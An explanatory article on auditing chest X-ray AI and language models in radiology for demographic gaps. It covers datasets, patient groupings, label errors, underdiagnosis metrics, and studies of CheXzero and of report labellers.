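# Bias audits of language models in radiology reporting and the demographic gaps they have revealed

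## How language models enter radiology reporting and what a demographic gap is

A bias audit of a language model in radiology tests whether the model works equally well for patients of different sex, race and age. Language models are programs that learn to produce text from large collections of text. Many of those in radiology are vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Hospitals and companies use them to write, shorten, sort or explain radiology reports, in which radiologists describe what a scan shows. A demographic gap is a difference between groups of patients in how well a model does this work, or in how it describes and treats them.

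### The report and the five places where a model enters

According to Physics World, an X-ray usually goes into the hospital's picture archive and then to reporting software, where the radiologist studies it alongside the clinical data and writes the report. Most reports have two main parts. The findings describe the image region by region, noting for example that the heart is enlarged, there is fluid at the base of the left lung, and the ribs are intact. The impression gives the conclusion in a few lines, for instance that the picture fits heart failure, sometimes with advice on what to do next. A busy doctor who ordered the scan may read only the impression, and so may never see a finding that was left out of it.

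The oldest use of a model is to classify the image, by taking an X-ray and returning a score for each finding on a list. Earlier classifiers needed many labelled examples of every finding. A vision-language model can do without them because the user describes the finding in words. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, by asking it whether the patient had a named disease. Related products are now on the American market. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, September 2026) reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

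In report generation, the model writes the findings or the impression from the image, and a radiologist edits the draft. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed 11,980 readings in live care at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient with the drafts, and radiologists who rated the reports saw no change in clinical accuracy or text quality. Northwestern researchers then turned to CT, and efficiency rose by nearly a quarter over 52,230 studies, according to Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*. In the prospective trial reported in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited drafts received a mean quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for colleagues who wrote unaided.

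Several companies want to sell such tools in the United States. In June, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the FDA had given its Breakthrough designation to Aidoc's drafting software, which covers more than 100 findings. The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not permit sales. At the end of November the tool was still investigational, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). A competitor, Harrison.ai, received the same designation that month. Its release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved its product and cites a pilot study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%. All these figures for speed and quality are overall averages, which can hold steady while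 one group of patients gets worse drafts.

A model can also start from text. It may condense a radiologist's findings into an impression, one of the tasks that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) audited in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, or it may label old reports. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes radiologists' prose as still largely unstructured and variable in its terms, so researchers run a report labeller over it, software that turns each report into a list of findings marked present, absent or uncertain. This step matters to an audit because, if the labeller makes more mistakes on one group's reports, a classifier trained on those labels can learn the mistakes, and a test set labelled by the same software will not expose them.

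The last use is to interpret a finished report or a written case, either by suggesting a diagnosis or the next test to a doctor, or by explaining the report to the patient in plain words. In *Patient-centered radiology reports with generative artificial intelligence*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2024) used a model to turn 685 spine MRI reports into summaries, patient-friendly versions and recommendations, and checked the results for invented content. Patients now open nearly half of radiology reports before the ordering doctor does, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), and some ask a chatbot what the report means, when there may be no radiologist present to catch a bad answer.

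### Measuring error in two groups

Suppose a model screens 200 patients for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Half belong to group A and half to group B. The model gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 and reports an effusion if the score is above 0.5. The hospital chose this decision threshold and uses it for all patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an effusion | 40 | 20 |
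| Model calls it present | 36 | 14 |
| Model misses it | 4 | 6 |
| Patients without an effusion | 60 | 80 |
| Model calls it present anyway | 12 | 8 |
| Model calls it absent | 48 | 72 |
| Sensitivity | 36/40 = 90% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Underdiagnosis | 4/40 = 10% | 6/20 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 12/60 = 20% | 8/80 = 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the model labels positive. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the finding whom the model labels positive. Underdiagnosis means labeling a patient who has a finding as free of it, and for a single finding its rate is 100% minus the sensitivity. The fairness gap on a measure is the best-served group's score minus the worst-served group's, which here is 20 percentage points of sensitivity. The model is three times as likely to miss the finding in a patient who has it in group B as in group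 A.

This gap doesn't show up in other measures, because group B has fewer sick people. The model is right about 84 of the 100 patients in group A and 86 of the 100 in group B, so its accuracy is slightly higher for group B. Of the patients it clears, 4 in 52 are ill in group A and 6 in 78 in group B, which is one in thirteen in both groups. An auditor therefore has to specify which error to compare before saying whether there is a gap. For a screening tool, that is usually clearing a patient who is sick.

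The AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the finding above a randomly chosen image without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It can't be computed from the table, which covers only one threshold. If the model scores everyone in group B a little too low, sick or healthy, but still ranks them in the same order, the group's AUROC stays the same while fewer of its members score above 0.5. Sensitivity and the false positive rate both fall, as they do in the table. Equal AUROCs therefore don't show that a model misses the same share of patients in each group.

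In nearly every study, what a false positive means depends on the label. Many datasets have a "no finding" label, which is positive when the image shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive for that label means that a sick person is marked as healthy. Yang and colleagues therefore measure underdiagnosis by the false negative rate for disease labels and by the false positive rate for "no finding".

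### Unequal performance and unequal treatment

The table shows a model that performs worse for one group. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this bias, meaning a difference in performance for or against a subpopulation. To find it, an auditor needs many real patients and a reliable record of what each one had.

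A model may also cause harm that a table of errors can miss, by describing or treating two patients differently although the clinical facts are the same. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) defines disparity similarly, as systematic variation in a model's outputs by characteristics such as gender, race or age. One study in the review, by Amin and co-workers, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simplify radiology reports and varied the racial context in the request. For both models, the reading level of the simplified text differed significantly between contexts. That is a problem even if the simplified texts contain no medical errors. The natural way to look for such differences is a counterfactual test, which runs the same case several times and changes only the patient's demographic description.

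A model can show one of these harms without the other. In the same review, one study found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy across racial and ethnic groups, while another found that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups. Omar and colleagues count racial or ethnic bias in 10 of the 11 studies that looked for it, but their own summary lists two of the 11 as finding no significant bias. They also warn that journals are less likely to publish null results.

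Not every difference in output is harmful. Age is clinically relevant, so it may be appropriate for a model to weigh heart failure more heavily for a patient aged 80 than for one aged 30. Differences based on stated race are much harder to justify when a model is simplifying a finished report, because the medical content is already fixed. How much an attribute should matter depends on the task, and no statistic can determine it.

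### The chest X-ray studies of 2020 to 2022

Interest in demographic gaps in this field began with image classifiers, before language models could draft usable reports. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image network on each of three public collections of American chest X-rays and on all three combined, about 707,000 images. They compared sensitivity across groups for each label and found gaps in every collection. In the Boston data, the only collection that recorded race, the gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups averaged 22.6 percentage points over 14 labels, ranging from 11.9 for "no finding" to 44.0 for pneumonia. Sensitivity for Hispanic patients was below that of the median racial group on 9 of the 13 disease labels. It was lower for women than for men on 10 of the 13, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for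 people on low incomes, were below the median insurance group on 10.

The racial figures probably overstate the typical disadvantage somewhat, because they use the extremes of six groups, including Native American patients, who made up only 0.29% of the total. The study's other well-known result is that gaps mostly did not follow a group's share of the cases, with 6 significant correlations out of 33. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each correlation used at most 14 labels and had to pass a strict correction for multiple testing. The smallest correlation to pass was 0.766, and most of those that did not pass were also positive.

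In 2021 the group studied underdiagnosis, the error that matters most in triage, in which the software marks a sick patient as healthy. They used largely the same models and measured the false positive rate of "no finding", with one threshold for all patients. In the Boston data, female patients, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and those with Medicaid had higher underdiagnosis rates than other groups. Intersectional groups, which combine two attributes, often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women.

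Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue from this that the models were biased towards classifying these patients as healthy, and not merely noisier for them, since noise would raise both error rates. The argument is reasonable, but a shared threshold alone could produce the same pattern, as in the invented table, so it leaves open how much of the bias comes from the scores and how much from the threshold. The study also reports the chance that a patient cleared by the model is in fact ill, and on that measure the disparities tended to reverse, favouring women and the young. When disease is more common in one group than another, no imperfect classifier can equalise all three error rates at once.

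The exception was the collection from the National Institutes of Health, a research hospital that admits patients for the illnesses it studies, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. Its test set included only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. The 2021 study also raises the more general concern that the labels came largely from automatic report labellers whose accuracy nobody had compared across groups.

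A classifier that sees only an X-ray could treat Black and white patients differently if it can detect race from the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone. The models reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists had generally assumed that predicting race this way was close to impossible. The obvious explanations did not account for these results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, diagnostic labels at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together about 0.65. In most cases, predictions from one ninth of the X-ray were almost as accurate as predictions from the whole image.

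The result does not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound from the same year, predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately. Its experiments suggested that the race predictions relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The finding has held up for X-rays in newer models. Yang and colleagues froze CheXzero, which had never received demographic labels, and fitted a simple predictor to its internal representation of 480 X-rays. The predictor identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while three experienced radiologists did barely better than chance on race. Information about race is therefore available to a model even when no one enters it. Predicting race well does not show whether the model uses that information when it looks for disease.

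### Why generated text came later

Audits of written output lagged behind audits of classifiers. As late as 2025, Chen and colleagues called the fairness of medical text generation largely underexplored, and they noted that text is harder to evaluate than a label. A classifier marks a finding as present or absent, while a report may say that the heart is enlarged, that there is cardiomegaly, or that the cardiac silhouette is wider than expected, and all of these may be right. A metric that counts shared words will give a correct draft a lower score if its phrasing differs from the reference report.

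Reducing the text to a list of labels solves that problem. However, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, an early clinical evaluation of drafted reports, points out that labels of presence or absence can lose a finding's severity, location and development over time. For example, a draft that described a large lung collapse as a small one would still be marked correct.

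A model's impression can also leave out findings. Chen and colleagues show two patients, a woman and a man, whose findings both include an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. The model's impression for the woman mentions both, but its impression for the man leaves out the enlarged heart. Every sentence in such an impression can be true, so a radiologist checking the draft can notice the omission only by going back to the findings or the image. One pair of patients cannot establish that the model leaves out findings more often for men than for women. To test that, an auditor has to decide which omissions matter and then count them over many reports from each group.

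## Assembling the test set, the patient groups and the reference labels

Such a count needs X-rays from many patients, each with its report and the patient's sex, age and race. Few public collections include all of these. According to *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), only four of 23 public chest X-ray datasets (17%) gave race or ethnicity.

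### Which images

Most audits reuse a few collections that hospitals have released for research. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) and *PadChest* (Bustos and colleagues, 2019) are the original papers describing three of them.

| Dataset | Origin | Images | Patients | Demographics | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
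| MIMIC-CXR | US, one Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | Age, sex; race and insurance through linked hospital records | English |
| CheXpert | US, Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | Age, sex | None |
| CheXpert Plus | The CheXpert images, re-released in 2024 | 223,228 | 64,725 | Age, sex, race, ethnicity, insurance, body-mass index, death, need for an interpreter | English |
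| PadChest | Spain, one Alicante hospital, 2009–2017 | over 160,000 | 67,000 | Age, sex | Spanish |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | US, one research hospital, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Age, sex | None |
| VinDr-CXR | Vietnam, two hospitals | 18,000 | No patient identifiers | Age, sex | None |
| ReXGradient-160K | US, 79 sites in three health systems | 273,004 | 109,487 | Age, sex, weight, "EthnicGroup" | English |

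Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 133 classifiers on ten public datasets, six of which contain chest X-rays. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had data on patients' race, and for CheXpert the researchers took it from the later CheXpert Plus release. Most of the public data for studying race in chest X-ray models therefore comes from one hospital in Boston and one in California.

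ReXGradient-160K, which was not in that comparison, could add to the data available for audits. Its metadata include a field for ethnic group, but Zhang and colleagues report only the distributions of age and sex, so their paper doesn't show how many patients have an entry for ethnic group. Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, drew 2,000 cases from the dataset, with equal numbers of women and men. They audited only sex and left age and ethnicity to future work.

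The Boston patients are also sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* describes MIMIC-CXR as skewed towards intensive-care and emergency admissions. Of its frontal images, 60.5% come from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients who can't easily get to the X-ray room. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used the data in 2021, about 100,000 X-rays had no race or insurance recorded, because the hospital had collected both only for patients admitted to intensive care. Their racial comparison therefore left out the people who went home from the emergency department, for whom a missed finding may matter most.

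An audit of generated reports has fewer images to choose from, because it also needs the radiologist's text. *RadEval* (2025) counts only 2,347 studies with a findings section in the official MIMIC-CXR test split. If that split has the same racial mix as the rest of the collection, about 150 of them belong to Hispanic patients and 76 to Asian patients. CheXpert Plus has no official test split, and only 47,328 of its 187,711 reports contain a findings section, although nearly all have an impression. Every report in ReXGradient-160K has both, because the researchers dropped reports missing either section. They used GPT-4o to extract the sections from the original text, so the reference reports have already passed through a language model.

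A model may also have been trained on popular test images. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the published training list of RAD-DINO, a widely used image model, and found 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images on it. They repeated their analysis after excluding RAD-DINO and another model with the same problem. Auditors of commercial systems usually have no such list, which is a good reason to add recent images from a hospital that has never released any. In any split between training and test data, all images of one patient should go on the same side, so that the model isn't tested on patients it was trained on. Auditors can't guarantee this with VinDr-CXR, because it releases no patient identifiers.

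### Which groups, and how small they become

Even a collection of hundreds of thousands of images leaves few patients in some groups. The test set of Lotfinia and colleagues had 10,972 White, 2,082 Black, 1,407 Asian and 552 Hispanic or Latino patients. Almost 6,000 others at the two hospitals, more than a quarter of the total, had another race or no race on record and were left out of the racial comparison.

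Each further division makes the groups smaller. The 552 Hispanic patients contributed 2,180 images. In CheXpert Plus, about 4% of images carry a positive label for fracture; at that rate, the Hispanic group would have about 88 images with a fracture. Dividing these by sex and into four age bands would leave an average of 11 per group, so one more missed fracture would lower a group's sensitivity by about nine percentage points. Researchers set a minimum group size, but it is low. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues omitted groups of 15 or fewer, while Lotfinia and colleagues required at least 20 labelled images, including at least one with the finding and one without.

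The groups are also spread unevenly over the two hospitals. All 552 Hispanic patients and 1,567 of the 2,082 Black patients came from Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford. Comparing Asian with Hispanic patients in the pooled data therefore largely means comparing Stanford with Boston, including their machines, their patients' illnesses and their radiologists' habits, so Lotfinia and colleagues also tested each hospital separately.

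The 2026 comparison shows no Hispanic patients from Stanford, probably because the two hospitals record ethnicity differently. MIMIC-CXR puts race and ethnicity in one field, so a patient cannot be recorded as both Black and Hispanic. Stanford's CheXpert Plus has a field for each, and the comparison used only the one for race, where a Hispanic patient may appear as White, Black or "other". RSNA advises researchers to keep race separate from ethnicity, and sex separate from gender. That is sensible for new datasets, but an auditor combining these two has to choose one scheme and lose information from the other.

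Many studies merge patient groups to make them larger. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) compares White with non-White patients, and patients under 60 with those 60 and over. Merging makes each average more stable, but a model that does better for Asian patients than for White patients, and worse for Black patients, could show no gap between White and non-White patients. *AI alignment in medical imaging* keeps only Asian, Black and White patients, to get balanced classes and stable training, so it has no result for Hispanic patients. I would trust a merged comparison more if the study also reported each group separately, even with wide margins of error.

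### Whose record of race, sex and age

Columns with the same name can record different things in different datasets. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe sex as self-reported in MIMIC-CXR and in the NIH data but assigned by clinicians in CheXpert. Race in MIMIC-CXR is also self-reported. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a prospective study of 1,054 X-rays, used ethnicity as observed by the investigators, with the categories Chinese, Malay, Indian, and "White or multiracial". An auditor who suspects that staff treat patients differently by appearance might even prefer observed labels, but they shouldn't be mixed with self-reported ones in a single comparison because the two measure different things.

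Self-reported race can also change from one admission to the next. Lotfinia and colleagues gave each Boston patient the race recorded most often across all their admissions, a rule needed only if some patients' entries change. Labeling errors of this kind put patients in the wrong groups, which usually makes the groups' scores more similar and hides part of a real gap.

A less obvious problem is that demographic details may not date from the time of the X-ray. MIMIC-CXR gives a patient's age at the first admission, so someone who returns four years later may be placed in too young an age band. The problem is worse for insurance in CheXpert Plus, which records each patient's status in February 2024, more than six years after the last X-ray. Researchers use insurance as a rough sign of income, but a patient who was on Medicaid at 60 may by then have moved to Medicare, the public insurance that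 mainly covers people over 65. Some entries are plainly wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues found a patient aged 238 in VinDr-CXR and treated the age as missing, but they left five patients aged 118 to 124 in the oldest band.

### Which age bands

Every dataset in the table records age, but studies group it differently. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used 20-year bands, starting with 0 to 20. *Apples-to-Apples* (Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues, 2025) separated children from adults at 18. Lotfinia and colleagues put everyone under 40 in their youngest band, which can hide results for the under-20s, the group with the highest underdiagnosis rate in the 2021 study. In MIMIC-CXR, under-20s supply 2.2% of the images and people aged 20 to 40 supply 19.5%, so about 90% of the images in an under-40 band come from the older group.

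A single cut at 60 also obscures gaps among the oldest patients. In MIMIC-CXR, about one in six images from patients over 60 come from patients over 80. If a model's miss rate were 12 percentage points higher for the over-80s and the same for everyone else, the rate for the whole over-60 group would be only 2 points higher. ReXGradient-160K is a better source of young patients than the earlier datasets, since about 17% of its patients are aged 0 to 20.

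### The radiologist's report as the right answer

The reference label for most of these images comes from the radiologist's report, and radiologists miss findings. The damage would be limited if they missed the same share in every patient group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that they may not, and that labels taken from clinical records are therefore "not an unbiased ground truth". Their example is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which doctors underdiagnose more often in Black patients than in white ones. This example concerns diagnosis in general rather than the reading of X-rays, so it makes unequal miss rates plausible but doesn't show how large the difference is.

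Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients with a pleural effusion and 100 without, and the reference labels come from radiologists who report 90 of the effusions in group A and 75 in group B. A model that copies the radiologists perfectly scores 100% sensitivity in both groups, so the audit shows no gap, although the model misses 10 effusions in group A and 25 in group B. If a better model finds every effusion, the 10 and 25 that the radiologists missed count as false alarms. Its false positive rate is then 9% in group A and 20% in group B, so the audit shows a gap that the model doesn't have.

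Generated text has the same problem, because a draft loses marks for mentioning a real finding that is missing from the reference report.

Some evidence suggests that reports and images often lead to different labels. Chambon and colleagues compared software labels with radiologists' labels using F1, a score that is 1 when the labels match perfectly and falls with both missed and invented findings. The best score was 0.93 against radiologists who had read only the reports, but 0.44 against those who had read only the images. Jain and Smit (2021) had found a similar split. Their software, which predicts from a report how a radiologist would label the image, agreed with the image readers better than radiologists who labelled the reports did.

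The 0.44 is an average over 14 labels, some of them rare, on 154 cases, and it counts "uncertain" as positive, so it is not the share of reports that are right. Unlike the image readers, the radiologist who wrote the report may have known the patient's history and seen earlier scans, so the report is probably more accurate in some disagreements. Auditors who want to know whether a model misses disease would still benefit from having several radiologists read a sample of images from every group without seeing the original report. VinDr-CXR already has labels from radiologists but no race field.

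An auditor also has to decide how to treat uncertain and unmentioned findings. In CheXpert Plus, 2.7% of images have a positive label for pneumonia and 8.4% have an uncertain one, for reports with phrases such as "may represent pneumonia". Another 88% of the reports don't mention it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues counted every label except positive as negative. Lotfinia and colleagues left out images with uncertain labels and counted unmentioned findings as absent, while *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* ignored both. Chambon and colleagues' rule of counting uncertain labels as positive would raise the share of images with pneumonia from 2.7% to 11%. If radiologists hedge more often about one group, such as frail patients who can only be X-rayed lying down, the choice of rule changes that group's score more than the others'.

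### Errors of the report labeller

Few research teams can read hundreds of thousands of reports by hand. For PadChest, physicians labelled 27% of the reports and a neural network labelled the rest. The NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR labels all come from software. According to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, later studies found the NIH labels significantly less accurate than first reported. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* notes that the CheXpert labeller produced the labels for both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. These are the two collections that include data on patients' race, so if both show the same racial gap, a shared labelling error could be the reason.

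Santomartino and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools*, compared four labelling tools across patient groups, which nobody had done as of 2021. Three radiologists marked 14 labels in 3,665 reports from Indiana University and in 692 MIMIC-CXR reports, which the team had chosen to balance age, sex, and race and ethnicity. The tools then labelled the same reports.

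| Tool | Method | Accuracy, Indiana | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Hand-written rules | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| RadReportAnnotator | Deep learning | 82.9% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4 | Large language model | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| cTAKES | Hybrid | 84.7% | 88.7% |

Error rates differed by age for every tool on both datasets, except RadReportAnnotator on MIMIC-CXR. CheXpert, RadReportAnnotator and cTAKES did worst on patients over 80, with a mean error rate of 15.8%. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* says all four tools did worst on this group, but GPT-4 had its highest error rate, 8.3%, in patients aged 60 to 80.

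The ranking of the tools is less secure than the table suggests, because their accuracy scores cover different numbers of decisions. CheXpert and cTAKES were scored on all 9,688 (14 labels for each of 692 reports), but GPT-4's accuracy covers 7,336 and RadReportAnnotator's only 3,114. The age result could reflect bias, but it could also arise because older patients tend to have more findings. A report with five findings and a comparison to last year's scan gives any tool more chances to make a mistake than a report of a clear chest. The cause hardly matters for an audit, because the wrong labels end up in the data either way.

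Labelling errors affect both the training labels and the test labels. If the labeller often overlooks effusions in patients over 80, a classifier can learn to give these patients lower scores, because age is visible in an X-ray. Many of those misses then count as correct if the test labels come from the same tool. In a passage quoted by AuntMinnie, Santomartino and colleagues suggest that labeller bias may explain some of the bias in image models.

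A labeller with the same error rates in every group can still distort an audit if disease is more common in some groups than in others. For example, a labeller might recognise 95% of reports with an effusion and wrongly mark 5% of those without. If 400 of 1,000 older patients have an effusion, it marks 380 of them correctly and adds 30 patients without one. If 100 of 1,000 younger patients have an effusion, it marks 95 correctly and adds 45. An image model that never makes a mistake would call 380 of the 410 labelled older patients positive, a sensitivity of 93%, but only 95 of the 140 labelled younger ones, or 68%, so the audit would report a false gap of 25 points. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* explored this effect with 10,000 synthetic cases and warns that labelling errors bias performance estimates, especially when the frequency of disease varies.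 Part of the high underdiagnosis rate in patients under 20 in the 2021 study could have arisen this way, since few of them were ill, but only a hand check of their labels would show how much.

Large language models are now replacing the older tools. Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*, describe a shift from programs that needed custom training for each task to general models that need only a well-written prompt. To test how this change affects group differences, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, trained classifiers on 243,331 MIMIC-CXR images, once with labels from the CheXpert rules and once with labels from a language model, and compared false positive rates between groups. With the language model's labels, the gap between Black and white patients fell from 7.1 to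 5.4 percentage points for a standard network, and by 18% and 19% for classifiers built on two medical foundation models. Gaps between adults under 40 and patients over 80 shrank by 35% to 46%.

The large improvement by age fits the finding that rule-based labels are least accurate for older patients. Khosravi and colleagues think the language model's labels are more accurate and consistent, but they don't state in their abstract which labels they used to score the test images. If those labels changed too, some of the improvement may come from the change in scoring rather than from better classifiers. The experiment also measures the labeller only through its effect on other models. A direct test would repeat the 2024 design with current language models, enough patients in each group, and radiologists marking the reports.

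The test set should include children. Independent evaluations for that age group remain scarce, so *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?* (Hegde, Ninan and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial labelling tools from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and John Snow Labs, and open-source models, on children's chest X-ray reports.

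## Measuring missed findings when a model classifies images

Once the images have labels, the auditor can run the model on them and count the findings it misses in each group. A vision-language model must first turn a written description into a score, and the auditor needs to know how it does this to see where a gap between groups can arise.

### How CheXzero classifies an X-ray

Much of the detailed evidence concerns CheXzero, which Tiu, Talius and colleagues trained on 377,110 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and the accompanying reports (*Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, 2022). The model has an image encoder, which turns an X-ray into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for text. The researchers fed it 64 X-rays at a time with the impressions from their reports, and adjusted both encoders so that each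 image's embedding moved closer to that of its own impression and away from those of the other 63. They never labelled any patient as having pneumonia, so the model had to learn the link between the word and the image from the radiologists' reports.

The trained model can then look for a finding without any labelled examples of it, which researchers call zero-shot classification. It takes four steps:

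1. The user writes a positive and a negative text, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".
2. The encoders produce embeddings of the X-ray and of both texts.
3. The program computes how similar the image is to each text, on a scale from −1 to 1, and turns the two similarities into a score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is above the decision threshold, the program reports the finding.

With $s_+$ for the similarity to the positive text and $s_-$ for the similarity to the negative one, the score is

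$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + e^{s_-}}$$

An X-ray with similarities of 0.30 and 0.22 gets a score of 0.52. Scores this close to 0.5 are normal for the model. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found that all of CheXzero's scores in one test were around 0.5, although the model still ranked sick patients above healthy ones fairly well.

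A threshold of 0.5 would therefore have no clinical meaning, and someone has to choose a better one using images with known labels. This means CheXzero needs labels to give a yes-or-no answer, even though it learns without them. Tiu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each finding on CheXpert's validation set, which contains 200 studies. If those studies have the same racial mix as the rest of the collection, only about 11 come from Black patients.

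With these thresholds, the model's average F1 over five conditions was 0.606, against 0.619 for three radiologists, a difference that was not statistically significant. The wording of the prompts also matters. Tiu and colleagues warn that the model may do poorly if the training reports described a condition without using the term in the prompt. Two audits of CheXzero can also differ on the same images because auditors have used different prompts. Yang and colleagues paired "The patient has pneumonia" with "The patient has no pneumonia", while Sourget and colleagues paired "Chest" plus the name of the disease with "Chest No Findings".

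An auditor can compare demographic groups by the share of findings the model misses at a chosen threshold, or by AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. An auditor can also test whether the model's embedding reveals a patient's race, sex or age. Of these measures, only the share of missed findings shows how often the model would clear a sick patient.

### Five datasets and three radiologists

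Yang and colleagues ran CheXzero on five public collections, after removing images with missing demographic details.

| Dataset | Images used | Aged 18–40 | Over 80 | Black patients | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 357,167 | 49,353 | 53,935 | 55,611 | Software |
| CheXpert | 223,458 | 30,808 | 35,924 | 11,999 | Software; radiologists for 666 test images |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 31,037 | 1,019 | Not recorded | Software |
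| PadChest | 160,736 | 14,033 | 37,562 | Not recorded | Physicians for 39,053 images; software for the rest |
| VinDr-CXR | 5,323 | 874 | 260 | Not recorded | Radiologists |

The group columns give the number of images in each group. Yang and colleagues grouped patients by sex, by age (five bands) and by race (Asian, Black, white and "other"). They also combined attributes, for example to compare Black women with white men. They did not use a separate group for Hispanic patients.

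Underdiagnosis again means a missed disease or a false "no finding". The *underdiagnosis disparity* is the difference in underdiagnosis rate between two named groups, such as women and men, or patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40. Comparing a named pair avoids exaggerating the gap by picking the best and worst of many groups, but it can miss a disparity that affects a group outside the pair.

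Yang and colleagues set the thresholds by maximising Youden's J on a validation set. J is the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, so it gives equal weight to the rates of missed disease and false alarms. They argue, however, that missing disease is worse than a false alarm in screening. A hospital that agreed would choose a lower threshold, which would miss fewer findings in every group, but the gaps between groups at that threshold could be larger or smaller than the published ones.

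In the Boston data, the model wrongly cleared women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients more often than others. The rate was higher for Black women than for Black patients or women as a whole. Among women, the rates for those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points. Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found in older classifiers. Using the same threshold for every group could produce this pattern. Yang and colleagues report consistent disparities in CheXpert, the NIH data and VinDr-CXR, and similar ones for a second vision-language model, KAD.

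CheXzero had probably already seen most of the X-rays in the Boston test, because the group sizes given for that result are those of the whole collection, which the model also learned from. In training, the X-rays came with reports rather than disease labels. The other four collections are a fairer test of how the model would behave in a new hospital.

Zero-shot classification does not clearly produce larger demographic gaps than conventional classification. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional classifier that had almost the same AUROC for "no finding" (0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the conventional classifier). CheXzero had smaller gaps on Boston test images that neither model had seen, but the conventional classifier generally had smaller gaps on the other four datasets.

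Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on the 666 CheXpert test images, averaging the radiologists' results. CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists on overall accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.917 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central part of the chest), 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity. Its underdiagnosis disparities were significantly larger than the radiologists' for all three findings. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the *P* value for the comparison of Black women with white men was 1.58 × 10⁻²⁰⁶.

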